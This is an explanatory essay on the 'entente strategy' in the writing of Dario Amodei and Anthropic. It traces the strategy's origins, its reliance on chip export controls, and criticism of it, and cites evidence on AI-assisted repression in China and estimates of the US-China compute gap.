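# The Democratic Entente Strategy in the Writing of Anthropic's Leaders

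## What is the entente strategy, and where does it come from?

The entente strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). A coalition of democratic countries would gain a lead in the technology, use it to become militarily superior to its rivals, and share the benefits of AI with countries that take its side. Its remaining rivals would eventually find it better to join than to keep competing. "Entente" is French for an understanding, and English speakers mostly associate the word with the entente between Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

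The proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Amodei was a research scientist at Google Brain and then worked at OpenAI. He left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Michael Froman raised the cynic's view that Anthropic's mission is "all marketing".

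Amodei set out the strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on his personal website about how good the future could be if AI goes well. Most of the essay is about biology, mental health, poverty and work, and the entente takes up a few paragraphs in the part on peace and governance. Amodei has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience and calls himself an informed amateur in economic development, but he makes no such claim about international relations. He offered his version as a "starting prompt" and hoped that specialists in that field and others would write a better one.

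### Powerful AI, compute and chips

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expects it to resemble today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. It could do anything a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It could complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. The computers that trained it could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together on one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

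He avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which most other writers in this debate use, because he finds it imprecise and too full of science-fiction associations. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The essay concerns the five to ten years after it comes.

Compute means the specialised chips, and the computing done on them, that developers need to train and run such models. A developer with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of them. Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily control, because so few places can make the chips. American firms design the most capable ones. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Each of these steps took decades of accumulated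 skill and very large investments, so money alone is not enough for a newcomer to enter. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) names six places that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel.

No single member of that group could run the strategy alone. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, points out in *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) that partners like Japan control key inputs and can open or close their own markets. The members' interests also do not always match. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, also from RAND, Giambertoni (2026) considers export controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but adds that they reduce the revenue that funds research from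 which American hardware makers benefit.

At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public AI models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. In a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic credits export controls on chips for much of the gap. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close because of talented staff, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, which may affect its account. Zelikow and colleagues had warned in December 2024 that Americans were too complacent about their lead. They pointed to a model from the Chinese firm Tencent that beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading American model with freely downloadable weights, on a broad range of tests. They thought competence was already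 widespread and computing power might be the deciding factor.

### The 2024 passage, step by step

Amodei wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives, and his best idea for achieving this is the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would begin by doing three things at the same time.

The coalition secures its supply chain. Amodei does not elaborate, but given where chips are made, he presumably means that the coalition must keep getting chips, and the machines and materials used to make them, whatever a rival does.

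The coalition would scale quickly, meaning it would train larger models on more compute. The physicist Max Tegmark, who replied to Amodei the same month, called this phrase "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. Amodei does not use the word "race" here, but scaling quickly against an adversary seems to amount to one.

It also blocks or delays its adversaries' access to "key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment". The list includes equipment because a country that can buy the machines can build its own factories, which makes a ban on finished chips ineffective. This part of the plan was already American policy, because Washington had restricted sales of chips and equipment to China since October 2022.

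The strategy is meant to give the coalition a "clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". Amodei does not specify this advantage in months or name the coalition's members or adversaries, although a few paragraphs earlier he mentions China's failure to liberalise and a second Cold War with an authoritarian bloc.

The coalition would use its lead in AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share of the technology's benefits, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries as long as they backed its efforts to promote democracy. He likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered help with civilian nuclear technology. The rest of the essay shows how large he thinks these benefits could be. He considers it reasonable that perhaps half of the health gains from AI could reach even the poorest countries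 within five to ten years, and his "dream scenario" for the developing world is 20% annual economic growth.

As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they face the same offer as everyone else, which is to stop competing with the democracies in return for all the benefits and not having to fight a stronger opponent. The strategy succeeds when the benefits of joining and the danger of holding out make accepting the better choice for them too.

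Amodei hopes that democracies will eventually be too strong for any autocracy to conquer, undermine or sabotage. Those democracies might then "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He calls the optimistic version an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved, and links it to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had won for good.

The entente deals with relations between states. Amodei also hopes, more loosely, that AI can help democracy against autocracy inside each country. Democratic governments with better AI could counter hostile propaganda and offer information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical means to block. He doubts that they would need propaganda of their own. He imagines dissidents carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. An autocrat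 considering the coalition's offer would presumably see this as a reason not to accept.

Amodei hedges the proposal. He calls the entente his "current guess" and describes a return to 1991 only "optimistically". The democracies' lead may be temporary, and he says only that they "may" be able to turn it into a durable advantage. He expects the strategy to be "very difficult to achieve" and thinks it would require close cooperation between democratic governments and AI companies, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance the carrot and the stick. He is much firmer about the aim, writing that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". That fear is a reason to want some strategy even if this one is bad, but it doesn't show that this one would work.

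Many readers know the passage from Tegmark's reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which reproduces most of it word for word. However, the quotation starts after "My current guess" and stops before the warning about difficulty, so the plan reads as more confident than it does in the original essay. Tegmark also omits the sentence about a durable advantage, the most ambitious claim in the passage, which makes the plan seem less ambitious. He keeps the parenthesis about a merely temporary advantage. These cuts don't damage his main argument, which is about what happens if countries scale quickly at all, but they matter to anyone who wants to know how committed Amodei was in 2024.

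### The RAND paper and *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*

In a footnote, Amodei writes that the name is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". Tegmark accordingly attributes the term to both Amodei and RAND.

RAND does not appear to have published any paper under that title in the two years since, so outsiders cannot tell how much Amodei took from the draft or whether its writers would have accepted his summary. RAND's published work on the subject does not add up to an entente policy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six archetypal strategies for the United States and draw lessons from them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want Washington to put avoiding disaster first on the way to AGI,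 whatever course it takes, and state that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race. RAND's researchers write under their own names and disagree with one another, so these works do not amount to a rejection of the entente, but they do make it misleading to call the entente RAND's strategy.

The closest published proposal to Amodei's is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, released on 4 December 2024, two months after his essay. It was written by Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, president of RAND. The paper urges the United States to start "working very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Like Amodei's plan,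 it includes a coalition whose members control choke points in the supply chain, a partnership between governments and private companies, and Atoms for Peace as a model to learn from.

This is probably not the promised paper under a new title. It never uses the word "entente", and it expressly leaves aside plans for how the American military should use AI, which removes the stick from Amodei's strategy. It proposes a defensive coalition that would study what "the worst people in the world" might do with advanced models, build dangerous capabilities in order to understand them, and prepare countermeasures. The paper takes no position on how near AGI is. It describes this defensive work as a "base camp" and treats whether governments should push on to the "AGI summit" as a separate question, to be settled later.

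The two proposals differ just as much on who belongs. Zelikow and colleagues propose groups of different sizes. The smallest, which would handle the most sensitive work, grows out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They would not automatically extend it even to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that adds Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A wider group would consist of countries that supply AI hardware, and China could join if it set up its own safety institute. Scientific panels that already include China are wider still. Zelikow and colleagues would include China in the wider groups from early on, whereas in Amodei's passage an adversary joins only at the end, after isolation has changed its calculations.

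They are also more cautious than Amodei about offering benefits to other countries. They describe a scheme in which leading AI countries share benefits with states that accept safeguards on their own AI work, possibly enforced through export controls on key hardware. They call the idea worth considering but don't endorse it yet, because governments have not worked out their own relations with the companies that control the technology. Those states would have to promise to follow safety rules, whereas Amodei would have them support a strategy to promote democracy. The scheme is older than either text. The four authors trace it to Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which the legal website Lawfare published in July 2024, three months before *Machines of Loving Grace*. They had shared some of their own ideas at a conference that same month, and RAND and Carnegie sponsored other meetings. Amodei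 most likely gave a name and an unusually bold ending to arguments that were already circulating in Washington.

### Who speaks for the strategy

The entente strategy began as Amodei's personal opinion. He published it in the first person on his own website and thanked "many people at Anthropic" for reading drafts. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, made a similar case for American advantage in a newspaper article. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is critical of the industry, cites that article, along with work by Schmidt and others, as an example of the claim that fast, universal adoption of AI marks America's advantage over China.

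Anthropic has since adopted much of the strategy's content as its own position. In its paper on 2028, the company presents two scenarios for that year, by which it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, America has defended its lead in compute, with policymakers tightening export controls, disrupting Chinese distillation and speeding up the adoption of AI in democracies. This closely matches the supply-chain half of the 2024 passage, and as a corporate position it carries more weight than a chief executive's guess. Anthropic would also be one of the private companies whose cooperation Amodei thinks the strategy needs, so it has a commercial interest in governments agreeing with him.

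It is less clear whether the other founders share this view. Zelikow and colleagues thank Jack Clark, a co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, for pointing them to the paper on the Tencent model. In August 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 468* on research into whether rival AI firms could slow down together, and said that success depended on trust and transparency. A coordinated slowdown is in tension with "scaling quickly", but the research deals with rival firms, and a person could want American companies to slow down together while still wanting them well ahead of China. Neither item shows whether Clark supports the entente.

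### Later texts

These are the main later statements by Amodei and Anthropic.

- **January 2025:** Amodei and Pottinger's article in the *Wall Street Journal*, which argues that the United States can keep its advantage in AI and should tighten export controls.
- **January 2025:** Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", which defends the controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model.
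- **January 2026:** Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI; its central demand, in The Decoder's summary, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.
- **2026:** Anthropic's paper with two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028.
- **Late 2026:** Amodei's writing on pacing, his term for deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

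## Why does Amodei think democracies must lead?

Amodei's case for democratic leadership starts from a fear of what autocratic governments could do with powerful AI, both to their own people and to other countries. He gave the fullest account of it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in the part on the misuse of AI for seizing power. Amodei does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

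1. Autocratic governments need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a point of cruelty past which those people will not go.
2. Powerful AI could do the same work without any such limit.
3. A government with that kind of AI could watch and repress its population so effectively that reform or revolt would be extremely hard.
4. If one country's military controlled powerful AI and other countries had nothing comparable, they could not defend themselves. Amodei compares this to a war between humans and mice.
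5. An autocracy that got far enough ahead could therefore impose a totalitarian dictatorship on the whole world.
6. Only a state or coalition with comparable AI could hold it off, so democracies need to have such AI, and preferably better AI.

Amodei therefore thinks that, at some level, democracies can respond to autocratic threats only if they "match and outclass them militarily".

Much of the argument depends on the claim that authoritarian governments are limited by their need for human enforcers. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an informer may keep quiet about a neighbour. A government that relies on such people has to consider how much they will put up with, and it can fall when enough of them stop obeying. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei applies the point to armies, arguing that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone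 army to object to an illegal order. Anthropic now also takes this position as a company. Its *2028* (2026) says that dependence on human enforcers has historically limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this dependence.

### The four tools

Amodei describes four uses of AI that could create or entrench an autocracy. He accepts that some of them are legitimate for defence, but thinks they tend to favour autocracies.

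Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with powerful AI on board and all directed by a still more powerful system. Such a swarm could defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. This is a prediction, since the drones used in Ukraine are mostly not fully autonomous.

AI surveillance would do the work of informers and analysts. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful system could probably break into any computer, then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. If governments could plant or take over enough recording devices, it could do the same with spoken conversations. The main change would be that AI could read all this material, which nobody has had the staff to sort through until now. He finds it plausible that a government could generate a list of everyone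 who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly.

AI propaganda would make force less necessary. People already form romantic attachments to chatbots, and some users have developed what the press calls "AI psychosis". Amodei infers that a much stronger system could persuade many people, perhaps most, to adopt any ideology if it had years of information about them and was part of their daily lives. This is the most speculative of his four fears. The people in his examples mostly sought out the chatbots, and a population that knew who was running the system might be more suspicious of it.

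AI could also give strategic advice, as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. It could plan diplomacy, military campaigns and economic policy, and work out how best to combine the other three tools. The fear here is more that one government would outthink all the others than that it would lose its human enforcers, since AI would be replacing advisers, who have never been much of a check on cruelty.

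### Whom he fears most

Amodei then ranks the actors who might use these tools by their access to AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the western region of Xinjiang. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. He says he has no animus against the country. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that his concern was the form of government, and that his view would be "completely different" if China had liberalised over the previous 10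 to 15 years.

Amodei's next concern is democracies with advanced AI. He wants to arm them, but he worries that tools which need very few operators could let a government bypass the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

Below them he places non-democratic countries with large datacenters. Most of them have no companies that can build frontier models, but a government could seize a datacenter that a foreign company had built on its territory and use the AI running there. Amodei ranks AI companies last. They control datacenters, train the models and are in daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle brainwash. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need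 to do would be illegal. He admits that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the low position of AI companies in Amodei's ranking "curious". Judged only by access to AI, they would rank at or near the top. Amodei can put them last only by giving more weight to armies, police forces and legal authority, which he himself argues AI could make easier to replace.

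### Why a balance of power would not satisfy him

Even if all this is true, democracies might only need to keep up. If several countries have powerful AI, each can use drones against the others' drones and better cyberdefences against the others' hackers. Amodei agrees that such defences could work, but only for a country whose AI is comparable to its attacker's. The case for keeping up therefore depends on whether the world can maintain a balance of power in AI.

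Amodei doubts that a balance between rival powers with equally good AI would last, because each generation of AI can help build the next and the leader might pull away. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker with powerful AI. Even a stable balance, he argues, could be terrible. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates are too strong to conquer one another, and each tyrannises its own people. Rival powers with equally good AI could end up the same way, with governments that neither foreign rivals nor their own people, who would have no powerful AI, could overthrow.

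This is a good answer to anyone who worries only about conquest, but it also raises a problem for the entente strategy. A lead does not free anyone in the other bloc, and Amodei does not expect it to last long. He told Schneider that a gap of more than two years was not feasible and that countries would eventually have to work out some kind of international governance.

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China should not both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Amodei accepted that governments in general would eventually get powerful AI and that some of them might be authoritarian. He wants democracies to hold "the stronger hand" when countries negotiate "the rules of the road", but said he was not advocating that they simply declare themselves in charge. Patel doubted that a decisive moment would come. When they had spoken three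 years earlier, he had expected one within two or three years, but AI had just kept improving and spreading. Amodei replied that there might be one critical moment, a few of them, or a critical window in which AI gives whoever has it first a large advantage in national security.

Amodei's argument depends on AI being able to give someone a sudden advantage. If AI instead spreads gradually, it is hard to see how a lead of a year or two would help democracies in negotiations.

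### Autocracy as an unacceptable form of government

Towards the end of the same part of the essay, Amodei describes "an even stronger version" of his position, in which AI-enabled totalitarianism could be so dark that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution. In 2024, the coalition's offer to an autocracy was peace and the benefits of AI if it stopped competing with the democracies. If the coalition acted on the stronger version, the autocracy would also have to change its form of government.

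Patel took the passage to mean that the CCP could not exist after AGI and that the leading country should get to decide which kinds of government the world allows. Amodei answered that he had been exploring the view, not necessarily endorsing it. The essay's wording mostly supports this, since he introduces the idea as a position that it is "possible to have". He also agreed with Patel that if democracies committed themselves to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would do things now that could lead to instability.

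Amodei endorses the weaker claim that authoritarianism may become "a graver thing" in the age of AGI. He thinks democracies, which now tolerate it in a way they would not tolerate genocide, will have to decide how to deal with it. He hopes that dictatorships will become "morally obsolete". Patel asked why the comparison with feudalism should give anyone hope, since a new technology could just as well make democracy obsolete, and Amodei conceded that it "could go either way".

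Mowshowitz gives a reason to take the unwelcome possibility seriously. Democracies have historically done well partly because states need their people to work, fight, have ideas and carry out policy. That dependence restrains autocrats and gives voters in a democracy much of their power. If AI replaces people in all of these roles, the foundations of democracy fail by default.

By June, Amodei's conditions were more specific. Countries in the coalition his later essay describes keep full authority over their own affairs, and the coalition can admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they meet its standards. Members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards such as making autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures. He does not say that members must hold free elections, but a government that let independent courts shut down its drones would already be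 much less autocratic.

### AI-assisted repression in 2025 and 2026

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed evidence of how far the Chinese state has got. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government on defence and security, published the long study in December 2025 with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. It draws on procurement documents, corporate filings, job postings and tests of how Chinese language models handle politically sensitive images. Some of the detail comes from state media and from companies that sell the systems, both of which have reason to exaggerate how well the systems work.

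Online censorship is the clearest test of whether AI can replace human enforcers. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the work, scanning huge volumes of content and deleting banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship platforms to smaller firms, which makes it cheaper for those firms to obey the law. But the researchers reviewed more than 100 job postings and found that companies still hire people to interpret satire, coded speech and shifting political sensitivities, and to review material in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Companies have little commercial reason to build models that can monitor minority languages, so the state is paying for them. Ryan and colleagues expect future advances to reduce the need for human reviewers. AI models have improved a lot since they did their research, so the reviewers may already matter less.

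In the courts, AI is starting to limit what human officials can decide. Prosecutors in Shanghai use the "206 System", built by the Chinese company iFlyTek, which reviews evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that arrest and bail decisions drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors do not tell the defence how the system works. The city is also developing a case-handling system that uses language models. If it recommends prosecution, a prosecutor who wants to drop the case must explain why and fill in an approval form.

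This is about as close as the evidence comes to the mechanism that Amodei fears. The prosecutor can still be lenient, but leniency now takes more effort and leaves a record. In an older and harsher case from Xinjiang, early versions of the policing software wrongly classified some people as high risk, and the police had orders to follow it without question.

Other parts of the study are evidence against the idea that human reluctance was holding the system back. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI in the Chinese judiciary poses threats "of a greater degree, not type". This suggests that officials were already doing what the Party wanted in ordinary criminal cases. But this is weak evidence of whether soldiers would fire on a mass protest, which matters far more to whether a dictatorship could become permanent.

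China's prisons show how extensively officials would like to use AI to control people. Chinese state media claimed in August 2023 that the country had more than 100 "smart prisons". At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flags prisoners who seem angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. Prison authorities in Fujian province are using DeepSeek's AI to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and want to use the profiles to predict trends. Outside the prisons, the "City Brain" centre in Shanghai's Pudong district processes massive amounts of surveillance data, according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview about AI and state control in China.

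In May, the monthly digital rights report from Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) described tools from private Chinese companies that build in-depth profiles of individuals and even predict their behaviour. In July, HRIC reported on new surveillance and censorship technologies. These reports show that companies are building such tools, but not that the predictions are accurate.

The Insider lists Russia, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus alongside China as states that have added generative AI to their existing systems of control. It says that censorship, espionage, propaganda and force used to require many people and a lot of money, and that AI now lets China extend its control while keeping costs down. The Chinese province of Anhui reports that an AI system has cut the time prosecutors need to review certain cases by 50% to 70%.

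Human enforcers limit a government because they cost money and may refuse orders. The evidence so far is mostly about cost. AI is clearly making repression cheaper, and this alone would let governments do more of it. Amodei's fear of permanent dictatorship depends more on governments no longer needing people who might refuse, and none of these systems has yet let a government do without the soldiers and police it would rely on in a crisis.

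### Leadership, or only prevention?

If Amodei is right about where AI is heading, most of his argument supports stopping AI-powered repression wherever it occurs, and does not settle which countries should have the best AI. Some of his proposals do not depend on any country having a lead. He wants strict limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home, and an international taboo against its worst uses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. In June, he wrote that the world's most powerful nations should be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". Leadership looks like a means to an end here, because he offers strong protections as a fallback.

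Amodei would presumably say that democracies must lead because governments that want to use these tools will not respect a taboo unless a country or coalition with comparable AI can make them. That is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the leading democracies staying democratic while they hold the most powerful tools, as well as on the claim about human enforcers. That claim is itself a reason to doubt that they will, because if AI lets a government do without the cooperation of its soldiers and officials, it does so in a democracy as much as in an autocracy.

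### People who live under autocracy

A democratic lead in AI may not do much for people living under autocracies. A government that wants to control its own population needs better AI than the population has, and it can have that even if it is well behind the United States. Patel made this point to Amodei by imagining a North Korea whose AI is much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep the regime in power. The ASPI study fits this, since Chinese prisons and prosecutors are already using DeepSeek's models, which are not the best in the world.

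A lead could still help indirectly. Monitoring the conversations of more than a billion people would take an enormous amount of compute, so export controls might limit how much surveillance China can run even if its models are good enough. Democracies with a large lead could also, in Amodei's words, "contain" autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He does not explain how they would limit what a nuclear-armed government does inside its own borders.

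Amodei's most hopeful idea is to give the people of autocracies AI of their own. In 2024 he had imagined an AI that could coach dissidents. He suggested to Patel that every citizen might have a model that defends them from surveillance, and that perhaps no government could suppress such models and stay in power. He said he did not know whether this would work, and recalled that people had once had similar hopes for social media and the internet. A year before he spoke to Patel, Schneider had asked him whether openly available models might be a democratising force. He replied that he did not see how a flash drive with a model on it would help someone resist an autocracy, because such technology has its effects at scale. An AI that protected millions of Chinese citizens would therefore probably have to run in datacenters abroad, and they would have to reach it through networks their government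 controls.

The strategy could also make these people poorer. Patel argued that the West had been right to engage with China in the 1970s and 1980s, because more than a billion people became much better off even though the government stayed authoritarian. Amodei's answer is that democracies could sell authoritarian countries the products of AI, such as medicines, but not the chips and datacenters needed to make it. He told Schneider that democracies could also rent out time on their models for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking military uses. This would avoid much of the harm, but it fits badly with the entente of 2024, in which countries get the benefits in return for supporting the coalition. If China gets the benefits anyway, its government has little reason to join, but if the coalition withholds them, ordinary Chinese people go without.

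### The objection that the argument is strange

Amodei says that the people most likely to suffer from the CCP's AI-enabled repression are the Chinese themselves. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 essay in Current Affairs, finds it "strange" to go from there to an American military build-up. It argues that a country's authoritarianism is internal and does not show that the country threatens anyone else. In its view, Americans should judge whom to fear by which states are aggressive, and it considers the United States far worse than China on that test, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after the September 11 attacks and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president.

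Other critics share parts of this complaint. Amodei writes that AI-enabled autocracies would no longer face limits at home and that, "worse yet", countries could use AI to gain power over one another. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the export controls, calls this "worse yet" bizarre because countries have used almost every technology that way. He thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, makes the broader charge that Amodei and Anthropic hold their views on China as dogma and will not consider contrary evidence.

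The best reply is that the objection treats Amodei's two reasons for concern as one. The first is that permanent repression of more than a billion people would be a catastrophe even if it endangered no Americans, and outsiders can want to prevent it for the sake of the people who would suffer. The second is that repression spreads to other countries. China is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, and Ryan and colleagues report that it wants to use its minority-language monitoring on Uyghurs, Tibetans and others in foreign countries along the Belt and Road, its international infrastructure programme. Anthropic adds that Chinese exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

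Amodei's premises also imply an answer he does not state. A government that no longer needs either willing soldiers or a public that tolerates casualties has lost two of the usual reasons for avoiding war. Its past restraint would then be a poorer guide to what it might do with powerful AI.

That last point applies to Washington as well as Beijing, so it does not answer the complaint about America's record. Selling surveillance systems to foreign police forces is also different from conquering other countries. Amodei gives little evidence that China's leaders want to dominate the world, and ranks them first because of their AI industry, their form of government and how they treat people at home. He argues for outclassing China militarily as a precaution against what its government might do with a power no state has yet had.

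## How would the coalition gain its lead and persuade others to join?

The coalition would gain its lead mostly by keeping advanced chips away from China while American companies continued to train bigger models. It would then use the lead to make membership attractive to other countries. Amodei and Anthropic have worked out the first half of this plan in much more detail than the second.

### Why chips are supposed to decide the contest

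Amodei gave the reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. Shortly before, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and shares of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had fallen by about 17%. Amodei thought export controls were now even more important, although some commentators had concluded that they had failed.

His argument starts from scaling laws, under which models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. For example, he supposes that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability for less money, and he guesses that these discoveries cut the cost by about three quarters each year.

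Amodei thinks chips still matter just as much when training gets cheaper, because smarter models are so valuable that companies put whatever they save into training a better one. A technique that doubles what each chip can do also helps a company with a million chips more than one with 50,000.

He thought people were wrong to take DeepSeek's success as evidence that a company could keep up without chips. He judged that its V3 model, the basis for R1, performed close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing trend. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and he guessed that the major American companies had no more than two or three times as many.

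Amodei expected powerful AI to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have that many chips, so the open question was whether China would get them too.

Amodei thought that if China got the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both China and the United States. He did not expect this balance to last, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses of AI than the United States would and, with its large industrial base, could take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. He repeated his hope from 2024 that they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

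The controls would also limit what a country could do with a model it had stolen. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately, which would end the unipolar world as soon as it began. It also gives the likely answer, that they probably would not have enough chips to run the models at a competitive scale.

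Neither of Amodei's descriptions fits the world by the end of 2026, because Chinese companies are far behind American companies in chips but only months behind in models.

### The figures in Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 paper that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published it after the Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the power of each chip that the companies planned to release by the number he expected them to make.

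The 4% and 2% figures come from McGuire's generous estimate for Huawei, which assumes that it will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double the number in his median case. In the median case, Huawei reaches less than 3% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2027, so Anthropic chose the figures less favourable to its own argument.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached almost the same result by calculating how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Nvidia's to about 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin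 of error. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Anthropic's third figure, that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, is less certain. Anthropic credits it only to "one study", and the estimate assumes that Washington tightens its controls. It compares the compute that the two countries' AI companies could use, whereas the Huawei figures compare what two companies make. Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies can use older Nvidia chips, chips they rent abroad and chips from other Chinese makers, which is presumably why the gap looks smaller.

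Anthropic estimates that the United States leads in model intelligence by "at least several months", but calls the estimates uncertain. It thinks closing the loopholes might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but shows no calculation. In its good scenario, China does not match the leading American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply abroad.

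Amodei expected smuggling to stay limited because traders could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion. American prosecutors have since charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also blames distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts, though Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry.

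### How far ahead is the United States?

Outside estimates of the lead vary a lot. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Even the low end of Anthropic's target is close to the widest gap, and the high end is far beyond it.

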